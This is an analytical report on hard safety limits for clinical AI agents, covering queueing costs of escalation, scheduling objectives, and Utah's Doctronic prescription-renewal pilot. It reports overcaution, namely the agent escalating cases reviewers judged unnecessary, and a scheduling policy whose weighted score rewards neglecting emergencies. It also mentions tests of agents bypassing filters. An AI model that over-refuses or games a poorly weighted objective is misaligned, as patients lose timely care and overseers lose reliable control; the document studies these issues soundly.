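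These results are encouraging for short-term glucose control in hospital, where staff can measure the outcome several times a day. Effects on mortality are much harder to detect. A trial needs about 6,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22% to 20%. A good average outcome also doesn't show that the limits held, because an agent could improve glucose control while breaking a dosing rule once a week.

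### What a reviewer should ask for

Zhao proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" setting out its assumptions, tests and failures. For an agent with hard limits, a reviewer should ask for at least the following:

- The evidence for the rule, the code, the enforcement and the benefit to patients, each set out separately.
- The exact versions of the agent, filter and rules that testers used. When Gottesman and colleagues retrained a sepsis policy on the same data with a different random grouping of patients, its treatment choices agreed with the original's only 26% of the time, so tests of one version say little about the next.
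- The number of breaches, with the numbers of decisions, patients and hospitals behind it, and an upper bound where the number is zero.
- Breaches by patient group, with a bound for each group.
- Wrongly blocked actions, also by group, and how long the patients waited.
- Results with missing, outdated and stuck readings, with values just either side of each threshold, and with every action blocked.
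- Attempts to reach the ventilator, pump or prescribing system without passing through the filter.
- For any estimate from old records, the effective sample size, results from at least two methods, the scores of simple policies such as giving no treatment, and the share of the agent's choices that doctors rarely made.
- The policies that the builders rejected, and why.

Builders are less likely to report wrongly blocked actions, because a filter that blocks too much can still prevent every breach. Suppose a filter blocks 200 of 10,000 proposed ventilator changes, and clinicians who review all 200 judge that 50 were safe and useful. If 40 of those 50 involved patients with severe acidosis, the exception for acidosis is probably badly coded, even though three-quarters of the blocks were correct. The clinicians should also review a random sample of the changes the filter allowed. If they find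 nothing wrong in 300 of them, up to 1% of the 9,800 allowed changes, or 98, could still be unsafe.

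## Weighing limits against waiting times and throughput

Every case that a filter sends to a doctor takes some of the doctor's time, so other patients wait longer. A strict limit can therefore harm patients to whom it doesn't apply. The size of that harm depends mostly on how busy the doctor already is. A few extra cases barely lengthen the wait if the doctor has time to spare, but they can multiply it if the doctor is almost fully occupied.

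### A queue for one physician

Suppose an agent handles 30 prescription requests an hour and escalates some of them to a physician, who reviews 12 an hour on average. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), this is what queueing theory calls an M/M/1 queue. With x escalated requests an hour and a capacity of m reviews an hour, the average wait before a review starts is

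W = x / (m(m − x)).

If the agent escalates 30% of requests, x is 9 and the average wait is 9/(12 × 3) = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. If it escalates 38%, x is 11.4 and the wait is 95 minutes. At 40% the physician receives 12 requests an hour, exactly the number she can review, and the queue grows without limit.

Waiting harms patients, so a stricter rule can make them less safe overall. To see where that happens, we can count each hour of waiting as one unit of harm and each wrongly approved request as 100. If 5% of the extra requests that a stricter rule escalates would have been wrongly approved, and the physician catches them all, each extra escalation prevents five units of harm on average. The table compares stricter rules with a rule that escalates 30% of requests, in units of harm per hour.

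| Share escalated | Average wait | Patients waiting | Extra harm prevented | Extra harm from waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 min | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| 33% | 24 min | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.6 | +2.9 |
| 35% | 35 min | 6.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 | +3.6 |
| 37% | 62 min | 11.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 | +1.3 |
| 38% | 95 min | 18.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 | −3.8 |
| 39% | 195 min | 38.0 | 13.5 | 35.8 | −22.3 |

Stricter rules make patients safer until the escalation rate reaches about 35%. Beyond that, each further escalation does more harm than good, and above about 37.4% patients are worse off than they were at 30%.

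Escalating 38% is better than escalating 30% only if a wrong approval does as much harm as about 132 hours of waiting. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could easily do that much harm, but a wrongly renewed skin cream would not.

The waits also depend on the model's assumptions, and would be half as long if every review took exactly five minutes. The 95 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes days to build up, so waits would be shorter if the physician started each morning with an empty list. A second physician working from the same queue would cut the average from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half, so the main cost of the stricter rule may be that physician's salary rather than longer waits.

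### Who pays for one more escalation

Most of the waiting an escalation adds falls on other patients. At a 30% escalation rate, each extra escalated request adds 1.25 hours of waiting in total, of which only 15 minutes is that patient's own. At 38%, the total is about 33 hours, of which just over an hour and a half is the patient's own.

Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, derive a general rule for such decisions. A hospital should treat or admit a patient only if

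τ(x, s) > cₛ,

where τ is the direct benefit to a patient with characteristics x when the system is in state s, such as a given queue length. The threshold cₛ is the expected loss to later patients because this one has made the system busier. Hu and colleagues call it a dynamic shadow cost. Without it, patients who gain very little can fill the system and crowd out others who would have gained a great deal.

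The same reasoning applies to the physician's queue. If other escalations continue at nine an hour, one more adds an average of 15 minutes of waiting when the physician is idle, and 3.6 hours when ten patients are already with her or in the queue. With the harms assumed above, the agent should escalate a doubtful request if its chance of being wrong is more than 0.25% when she is idle, or more than 3.6% when ten patients are ahead.

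A threshold that moves with the queue suits doubtful cases, but it can't serve as a hard limit. The theory also assumes that earlier decisions don't affect the mix of patients who arrive later. This assumption fails if patients the hospital turns away come back sicker.

### Three objectives, three different choices

Let T be throughput and H some measure of harm. A manager can combine them in three ways:

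- A weighted sum maximises T − wH, where w is the weight on harm. Enough extra throughput can buy any amount of harm.
- A strict ordering minimises H first and uses T only to choose between options that tie. A tiny reduction in harm can cost any amount of throughput.
- A constrained objective maximises T while keeping H at or below a fixed limit. The manager can trade away anything that the limit leaves out, as well as any safety beyond it.

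*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates six operating rooms over a ten-hour day with 55 planned operations and about eight urgent cases. On about 39% of the 500 test days, five emergency patients also arrive together. Whenever a room is free, its agent chooses which type of operation to start next. The score adds the value of each completed operation and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the patient's delay, plus a small amount for overtime.

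Liu and colleagues compared their learned policy with six simple rules. The table gives the averages for emergency days under the learned policy and three of those rules. "Unserved" means urgent and emergency patients whose operation did not start that day.

| Policy | Score | Planned operations done | Unserved | Overtime (room-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned operations first, longest first | 838 | 54.4 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
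| Learned policy | 814 | 33.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Morning plan, with urgent cases started when a room is free | 777 | 31.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Urgent cases first, shortest first | 724 | 49.7 | 0.9 | 9.3 |

A manager who follows the weighted score would put planned operations first and leave 7.5 of about 13 urgent and emergency patients without surgery. One who puts avoiding unserved patients above everything else would choose the morning plan and give up 23 planned operations a day. One who maximises planned operations while keeping the average number of unserved patients to at most one would take urgent cases first and the shortest operations first. That rule completes nearly 50 planned operations, but the average delay is about three hours, compared with 1.4 hours under the morning plan, because the limit does not cover delay.

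The weights explain why a policy that is so bad for emergencies scores so well. A patient who never has an operation doesn't affect the score. An emergency operation adds 50 points, but a ten-hour wait subtracts 50, so operating after ten hours scores the same as not operating at all. For an urgent minor operation, the penalty exceeds the value after about four and a half hours, and operating then lowers the score. Thirteen room-hours of overtime subtract less than a point. A hospital would be very unlikely to choose these trade-offs deliberately, but anyone who sets weights without working through such cases can end up with them.

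Liu and colleagues did not make urgency a hard limit. Over all 500 simulated days, the learned policy had the highest score and left 0.4 urgent or emergency patients unserved, compared with 4.1 when planned operations came first. But it completed 45 planned operations a day instead of 54, and protecting urgent patients accounts for roughly that difference. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals with strict triage could add it as a hard constraint.

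### Triage order in an emergency department

Under strict triage, the most familiar ordering in medicine, a doctor who becomes free always takes the most urgent patient waiting. In the physician's queue at 38%, suppose a fifth of the escalated requests are urgent and she always reviews those first, without interrupting a review she has begun. Urgent patients then wait about six minutes and everyone else about 117. The average is still 95 minutes, so the ordering only shifts waiting from urgent patients to less urgent ones.

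Accumulated priority relaxes strict triage by giving each patient points for every minute since arrival, with urgent patients gaining them faster. Suppose category 2 patients gain eight points a minute and category 5 patients gain one. A category 5 patient who has waited two hours has 120 points and goes ahead of a category 2 patient who arrived ten minutes ago and has 80. Strict triage would always put the category 2 patient first, but it sets no limit on how long the category 5 patient can wait.

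Furian, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department*, tried to improve on accumulated priority in a simulated "typical" department with four doctors. For each simulated training day, a program that knew every arrival in advance worked out a near-optimal schedule. They then trained a model to imitate those schedules using only what staff would know at the time. The model significantly outperformed accumulated priority in most of the settings they tested.

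Their objective is again a weighted sum, combining waiting times with the share of patients who see a doctor within a target time (15 minutes for category 2, an hour for category 4). Each category 2 patient counts twice as much as a category 4 patient, with weights of 3 and 1.5. But the weights are multiplied by each category's share of patients (6.5% and 51.5%), so category 4 as a whole counts almost four times as much as category 2 (0.77 against 0.20). As long as both groups are below their targets, a rise of one percentage point in category 4 patients seen on time makes up for a fall of nearly four points in category 2. In one version, only the targets count, so once a patient has waited past the target time, waiting hours more doesn't affect the score.

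Furian and colleagues let their learned model select a less urgent patient before a more urgent one, so triage category was not a hard limit. They did require that no patient overtake another in the same category and that patients who need a second consultation see the same doctor again. Their objective scored waiting and missed targets with a fixed number of doctors, so it does not measure any throughput lost to either rule.

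The model excludes category 1 patients, the most urgent, because hospitals usually send them straight to resuscitation rooms, where they don't compete for the same doctors. This is in effect a hard limit, and the hospital has to reserve capacity to maintain it.

### A mask on transfers between wards

A hard limit may leave throughput unchanged if the agent can do nearly as well without the forbidden actions. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) simulated a hospital using about 60,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV and gave each department its own agent. Each agent can speed up discharges by up to 15% and accept all, some or none of the patients arriving at its department. An action mask is meant to remove transfers that break critical-care triage guidelines or that clinicians have no record of making.

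During 4,000 simulated hours with 25% more arrivals than usual, patients waited a total of 2,835 hours with the mask and 3,109 without it. The standard deviations were 972 and 677 hours, so the difference could easily be chance. The mask did not measurably reduce throughput.

The mask also had no measurable effect on the one safety outcome in that comparison. The rate of premature discharge from intensive care was 0.211% with the mask and 0.190% without it, although Zhang and colleagues credit the mask with preserving clinical safety. The agents' listed actions are a discharge speed and a share of patients to accept. Neither specifies a patient or a destination, so it is hard to tell which transfers the mask could have blocked.

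Early discharge itself only incurs a penalty. At the maximum speed-up of 15%, this is 1.5 × (e^0.3 − 1), or about 0.52 points, while the penalty for each waiting patient is one point. Before staffing costs, an agent therefore gains by speeding up discharges as much as it can if this removes even one patient from the queue. The reported rates of premature discharge are far below the 2.6% in the real records, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper defines premature discharge both as leaving intensive care without passing through a step-down ward and as leaving before the average length of stay.

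The agents' ability to refuse patients affected total delay far more than the mask did. When Zhang and colleagues removed that ability, total delay rose to 226,231 hours. It is unclear whether refused patients still count as waiting. If they don't, part of the improvement may come from leaving them out of the count.

### Equity limits in Thailand

Limits on inequality between groups can substantially reduce the total health benefit even when they look modest. Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built software that divides a health budget among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention in a region of 4.6 million people. They measure benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early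 death. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is zero if five income groups gain equally and rises as the gains become less equal.

The software enforces the budget and the equity limit by projecting each proposed plan onto the set of permitted plans. In the paper's worked example, the proposed plan costs 128 million baht against a quarterly budget of 125 million, and its Gini coefficient is 0.31 against a limit of 0.25. Projection lowers these to 119 million and 0.23 by cutting all four programmes, which leaves 6 million baht unspent. A planner would probably have moved that money to the poorest groups.

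The equity limit is designed to be hard, but it may not have been enforced in one experiment. When Songserm and colleagues removed equity from the agent's objectives, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.314, which an enforced limit of 0.25 should have prevented. However, 0.25 is the example value, and the experiments may have used a different limit.

In simulation, the most equal allocation, with a coefficient of 0.132, averted 16.3% fewer DALYs than an approach that targeted high-risk groups, with a coefficient of 0.247. The recommended plan lies in between, at 0.187. The researchers also measured the effect of their safety checks, which were gradual policy changes, a worst-case test and expert review. Without these checks, the software averted 867,142 DALYs over five years instead of 847,293, a gain of 2.3%, but it also produced 47 plans that experts flagged as harmful, politically infeasible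 or ethically problematic. The checks therefore reduce the benefit by nearly 20,000 DALYs for reasons of political convenience as well as ethics, and a citizen might accept only one of those reasons.

The software also ran in a twelve-month pilot in one province, where a composite health score improved by 23.1 points relative to a neighbouring province. But the provinces weren't assigned at random, and with only one in each group, any other change in either province could explain the result. The paper's other numbers also need some caution, since it describes 460,000 simulated people as 1% of 4.6 million, when they are 10%.

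### New York's ventilator guideline

New York State has an official guideline for allocating ventilators when there are too few. It lets staff exclude a patient at triage or at a later reassessment. People usually defend such a rule by arguing that it saves more lives by giving ventilators to patients who are more likely to survive with them. Because this is a claim about consequences, a simulation can test it.

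Grand-Clément (2021), in *Robust and Interpretable Sequential Decision-Making for Healthcare*, used records of COVID-19 patients intubated in spring 2020 to compare the guideline with first come, first served under different simulated levels of shortage. He measured survival, excess deaths and the number of patients excluded. Because all these patients had received ventilators, he could also count the survivors among those the guideline would have excluded. Most evaluations based on old records lack this check. He still had to assume what would have happened to the excluded patients without a ventilator, and he varied that assumption from optimistic to pessimistic.

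The effect of a guideline depends on the level of shortage. Suppose staff exclude ten patients who each have a 50% chance of survival with a ventilator and a 1% chance without, to keep ten ventilators free for patients with a 55% chance. If ten such patients arrive, the expected number of survivors rises by half a person. If only six arrive, the number falls from about 5.1 to 3.4, because four ventilators stand idle. The guideline would then lead to more deaths and lose its main justification.

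Grand-Clément also derived new triage rules in the form of short decision trees. One uses only the SOFA score for organ failure, one adds age, and another uses demographic details and other illnesses. Comparing deaths under the trees with and without age gives an estimate of how many more patients would die if using age were banned. Many people would keep the ban even if it led to several more deaths, because they think a 70-year-old has the same claim to treatment as a 30-year-old. That reason doesn't depend on how many people survive, so the simulation can't refute it, but they can use the simulation to see how many more patients might die under the ban.

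### Whether a limit should have a price

Some argue that certain limits must never be traded against other goals. Suppose a score subtracts 1,000 points for overriding a patient's refusal and one point for every hour of waiting. An override that saves 1,001 hours of waiting then counts as an improvement, although the other patients had no right to shorten their wait by having someone's refusal overridden. Those who hold this position also fear the effect of publishing how much a limit reduces throughput. If a hospital announces that ignoring insurance status means twelve fewer operations a month, they expect somebody to propose at every budget meeting to get those operations back.

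The opposing position is that every limit involves a tradeoff, whether or not anyone calculates it. When doctors, beds or ventilators are scarce, time spent on one patient is not available to another. Constrained training calculates the tradeoff automatically, because the multiplier estimates how much the objective would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. Hospitals also put a value on patients' time without meaning to. In the queue at 38%, a second physician would save patients nearly 18 hours of waiting for each hour she worked. At $150 an hour, that is about $8 for each hour of waiting saved. A hospital that could afford her but doesn't hire her has in effect valued an hour of a patient's time at less than that, and patients can't object to the decision if nobody tells them about it.

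The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital can measure how a limit affects waiting times and throughput without letting the agent break it. The agent never overrides a refusal, however long the queue, while managers use the measurements to decide how many doctors to employ and in what order patients are seen. The measurements could still create pressure at budget meetings to loosen the limit, but keeping them secret protects patients' rights poorly and makes it harder to identify limits that do more harm than good.

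When a limit lengthens waiting times or reduces throughput, the hospital's response should depend on why it has the limit. A rule that sends more cases to a doctor exists to prevent harm, so if it causes more harm than it prevents, the hospital should loosen it or hire more doctors. Rules that require respecting a patient's refusal or ban the use of insurance status have a different purpose, so long waits or low throughput are a reason to find more capacity rather than drop the rule.

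## Releasing an agent in stages and revising its rules

Once an agent has passed its tests, developers often release it in stages. At first a doctor approves every decision before it takes effect. Later, doctors review decisions after they take effect, and eventually they check only a sample. Utah has been trying this since the winter of 2025–26 with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews repeat prescriptions. State law reserves renewals for licensed clinicians, but Utah's AI policy office can suspend such a rule for a limited time to see how a product performs.

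### What the Utah agreement allows

The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although its published title is still Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It sets these limits:

- The agent may renew only the drugs on a fixed list, or formulary, which had 192 entries.
- It may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a treatment.
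- It may not renew controlled substances.
- Patients must prove their identity through an outside service and photograph the label or bottle. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records.
- Patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they see a clinician.
- The agent must escalate a case to a doctor if a newer prescription differs, information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

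Software can enforce some of these limits outright, while others depend on what the model makes of a conversation.

| Limit | What software can enforce | What rests on the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose and length of supply | A match with the formulary and the last prescription | Reading the label in the photograph |
| Newer prescription | A comparison of dates and doses | Little |
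| Number of renewals | A count since the last visit | Nothing |
| Drug interactions | A search for known dangerous pairs | Finding out everything the patient takes |
| Side effects and complications | A check that the patient answered each question | Asking well and understanding the answers |
| Complexity | Fixed criteria, such as the number of drugs | Everything else |

The agreement gives no values for its "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, so an outsider can't check whether the agent stays within them. Even a firm rule can rest on a judgement. Legion Health runs a similar Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs, with what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls "hard stops" for suicidality, mania and pregnancy. The stop for suicidality may well be absolute once triggered, but a model first has to recognise suicidality in what the patient writes.

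A fixed formulary is the firmest of Doctronic's limits, but its value depends on its entries. The signed list includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose American label limits tablets to five days in total, yet the agent's shortest renewal is 30 days. The list gives no dosage forms, so the entry could mean eye drops, though ketorolac appears under pain medicines rather than eye medicines. The list also includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate. Federal law controls some butalbital products and exempts others, so a filter that checked only for controlled substances might let this one through. Each entry should therefore specify a form, a dose range and a maximum duration as well as a name.

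### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

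Press accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the agent would act alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires all of them to be reviewed. The state has changed the terms since signing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

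That change improves on the original terms, under which 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one each. If the new groups follow the classes in the formulary, the five drugs that prevent clots will average 50 prescriptions each before doctors stop checking in advance, but the 42 heart and blood-pressure drugs will average only six.

Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase received a harmful renewal, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on the rate of harmful renewals at 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 12 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a harmful renewal, and doctors would find out only after the prescription had reached the pharmacy.

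Phase three can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are harmful. A random 5% sample misses both in about 90% of months (0.95²), so reviewers would need about seven months of samples for an even chance of including at least one. A better plan would be to keep reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample only the rest.

The agreement also sets no pass marks for advancing, though it lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent. Legion's agreement does set pass marks. Doctors must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first pass mark allows at most four disagreements, so an agent that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has only about a one in eight chance of meeting it.

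### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The agent escalated the other 28% of cases. Reviewers judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

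If those last percentages apply to every escalation, of 1,000 requests the agent would recommend 720 for renewal, and the first doctor would want more information on about 65 of these. The agent would escalate the other 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The state also reports a higher agreement figure of 97%, the share of recommendations for which at least one of two doctors found renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, not the 91% the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. If each doctor independently approved 10% of unsafe renewals by mistake, at least one of them would approve 19% (1 − 0.9²), nearly twice the share that a single doctor would approve.

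*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. That is encouraging, since some disagreement is normal between competent doctors. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer would see an unremarkable case and approve it. Fierce Healthcare also points out that the sample was small.

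After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had graded its system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most benefits are to be measured in later phases.

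How the overly cautious cases are handled matters more than the headline agreement rate. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of them. But the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, treats overcaution as desirable in a new system. Reducing unnecessary escalations is reasonable because each one uses a doctor's time, but reviewers wanted 69 escalations for every 31 they called too cautious. If a looser threshold released cases more or less at random, it would let through about two that needed escalation for every one that didn't.

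The company should therefore find out which question or trigger caused the 31% and change only that. The tuned agent would also need new testing. The agreement provides for regular updates to the agent's guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into its training, but the 250-patient count does not restart after a change.

Commercial incentives are another reason for care. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and a doctor's review of an escalated case presumably costs more. Unless the state or the patient pays for those reviews, fewer escalations will save the company money, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that its agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less".

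The state has begun an independent review of the reported data. About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In its October 2026 answers to the public, the office did not share any findings from the review or announce a move to phase two. The pilot's first term ended that month. The office may extend it, but not automatically.

### The medical board's objections

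In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its fourteen members signed. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A doctor has to consider whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

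The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, that several clinicians had examined the plan before launch, and that the agent itself assesses side effects, interactions and effectiveness. They invited the board to look at the data with them.

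This is a fairly convincing answer to the call for immediate suspension, because no renewal was being issued without a doctor's approval. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which doctors see a renewal after it has been issued or not at all. Approval by a company's own doctors is also a weaker safeguard than the state's letter implies, for the same reasons that limit the May results.

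The board did change how Utah runs these pilots, and its working group now reviews proposals with the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the first result, a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels. The company met the board before approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A hundred cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, but the usual harm from an acne cream is redness or peeling, so a shorter first phase is defensible for this pilot.

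Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two other pilots began at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human review.

Responsibility for a mistake is less clear once doctors stop reading each case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the state will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for the agent's renewals. Patients can still sue. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription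 Renewals* appeared in 2026, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after approval and nobody examines it as closely as the first time.

### Should the agent have to see the medical record?

Critics also asked how an agent could judge a renewal from dispensing data alone. Surescripts data can show that a patient collected metformin in June, but not that a blood test in July showed failing kidneys. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considered three options. Under a strict requirement, the agent could renew a prescription only if the company could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Under a soft requirement, the company would recommend both and record the reason if the patient declined. The third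 option was to leave the rules unchanged.

The office chose the soft requirement, mainly to preserve access. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. But under the strict rule, those patients could still have taken the free appointment, so only people who could not or would not talk to a clinician would have had no permitted alternative.

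The office also argued that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the signed list, which includes metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone. Doctors normally check kidney function, thyroid hormone and potassium respectively in patients on these drugs, and the memorandum mentions kidney tests for metformin. The office also relied on the doctors' review of every renewal, but that review ends with phase one.

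The memorandum makes a better argument when it compares the agent with ordinary care. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, and covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, so the medical board's description of a full reassessment each time is partly an ideal. The memorandum concedes, though, that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

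The same memorandum proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and preferably the whole class.
- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a doctor. Current laboratory values must be on file, and the patient must see a doctor at about day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year after that.
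- Never renew a short course of steroids automatically, and require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter for long-term prednisone.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

Most of these are good candidates for hard constraints, since software can check a date or whether a test result is present. But they also undo part of the office's main recommendation. A patient on apixaban who declines to share records can't meet the laboratory condition unless the results arrive some other way, so the soft requirement to share records becomes nearly strict for that drug.

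Rules written drug by drug can also miss similar drugs. The formulary includes ticagrelor, which can cause serious bleeding, as clopidogrel can, but the proposed screening omits it. The condition for chlorthalidone leaves out hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide and torsemide, which can also disturb the salts in the blood. A builder who adds a rule for one drug should search the formulary for others with the same danger and give a reason for each one left out.

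### What overrides can tell a builder

Once an agent is running, clinicians' overrides are the most plentiful evidence of whether its rules are right. Most research on overrides concerns warnings in prescribing software. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many warnings concern something the doctor already knows or has planned for, such as an interaction they intend to monitor, or a drug the patient has taken for years without trouble. Doctors who see many such warnings start to dismiss them without reading them.

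A high override rate does not by itself show that a rule is wrong, because doctors may be wrong to override it. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) covered about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode 77% of those about allergies and 78% of those about kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Although the override rates were almost the same, the allergy rules needed loosening, much as with the false penicillin labels, whereas doctors were usually at fault when they overrode the kidney rules.

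Reviewers therefore have to read a sample of overrides for each rule, including the clinicians' reasons. Suppose a metformin rule sends 200 requests a month to a doctor, who overrides it in 160 cases by renewing the prescription unchanged. If a pharmacist reads 40 of those 160 and finds that 35 patients had a newer, normal kidney test in another system, the remedy is to connect that system and keep the rule as it is.

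A very low override rate can be a warning too. A doctor who approves nine recommendations in ten may stop reading them closely, and the agreement rate then rises without any improvement in the agent. One way to measure this is to plant invented cases with known errors in the review queue. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, a 97% agreement rate is much weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy than it appears. The software must stop the invented prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy.

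### How quickly guidelines go out of date

A rule can be out of date even if nobody overrides it. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 American guidelines. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years and recommended reassessing them every three years. In *The Validity of Recommendations from Clinical Guidelines*, Martínez García and colleagues (2014) followed individual recommendations, which are closer to the rules in a filter, and found that about one in five was out of date after three years.

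At that rate, a hospital with 100 formalised recommendations would have about 20 obsolete ones after three years, without knowing which. The rate is an average, and it varies widely between subjects. Height will still predict the right breath size decades from now, but advice on a new class of diabetes drug may change within a year. The sepsis panel changed its advice on blood pressure in older patients five years after its previous edition.

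Each rule should carry a review date that suits its subject. Builders also have to decide what the software does if nobody reviews the rule by that date. A prohibition should normally stay in force, with a warning to its owner, because an outdated one usually leads only to an extra phone call to a doctor. A permission, such as a drug's place on the formulary, should lapse, so that renewals go to a doctor until somebody confirms the permission. Prohibitions that block urgent treatment are an exception, and the software should raise an alarm well before the review date if nobody has reviewed them.

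### Changing and withdrawing a rule

Changing a rule safely takes more than the version numbers, owners and tests that ClinGuard requires:

1. The owner writes down what changed and why, with the new source, and a second clinician checks the wording.
2. A solver searches the full set of rules for new contradictions.
3. Software runs the old and new versions on the same past requests and lists every case in which they differ.
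4. The new version runs silently beside the old one, so that staff can see whether the data it needs really arrive.
5. One clinic uses it first, and the old version stays ready in case the new one fails.

The comparison in the third step takes little effort and reveals many mistakes. Suppose a hospital adds the laboratory condition for apixaban and runs both versions on 10,000 old requests. They agree on 9,650. The new version escalates 330 that the old one approved, as intended, but it also approves 20 that the old one escalated. A stricter rule should never do that, so clinicians should read all 20. The programmer may have replaced the questions about bleeding with the new condition instead of adding it to them. Reviewing a sample of the 330 is enough to estimate how many patients will wait unnecessarily.

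A hospital should be able to tighten a rule faster than it loosens one. If a regulator announces a new danger, the hospital should be able to send every renewal of that drug to a doctor within minutes and do the paperwork afterwards. A looser rule can wait for all five steps, since keeping the old one in the meantime will mostly cause delay. The exception is a drug that patients can't safely miss, because suddenly blocking renewals may be more dangerous than loosening the rule.

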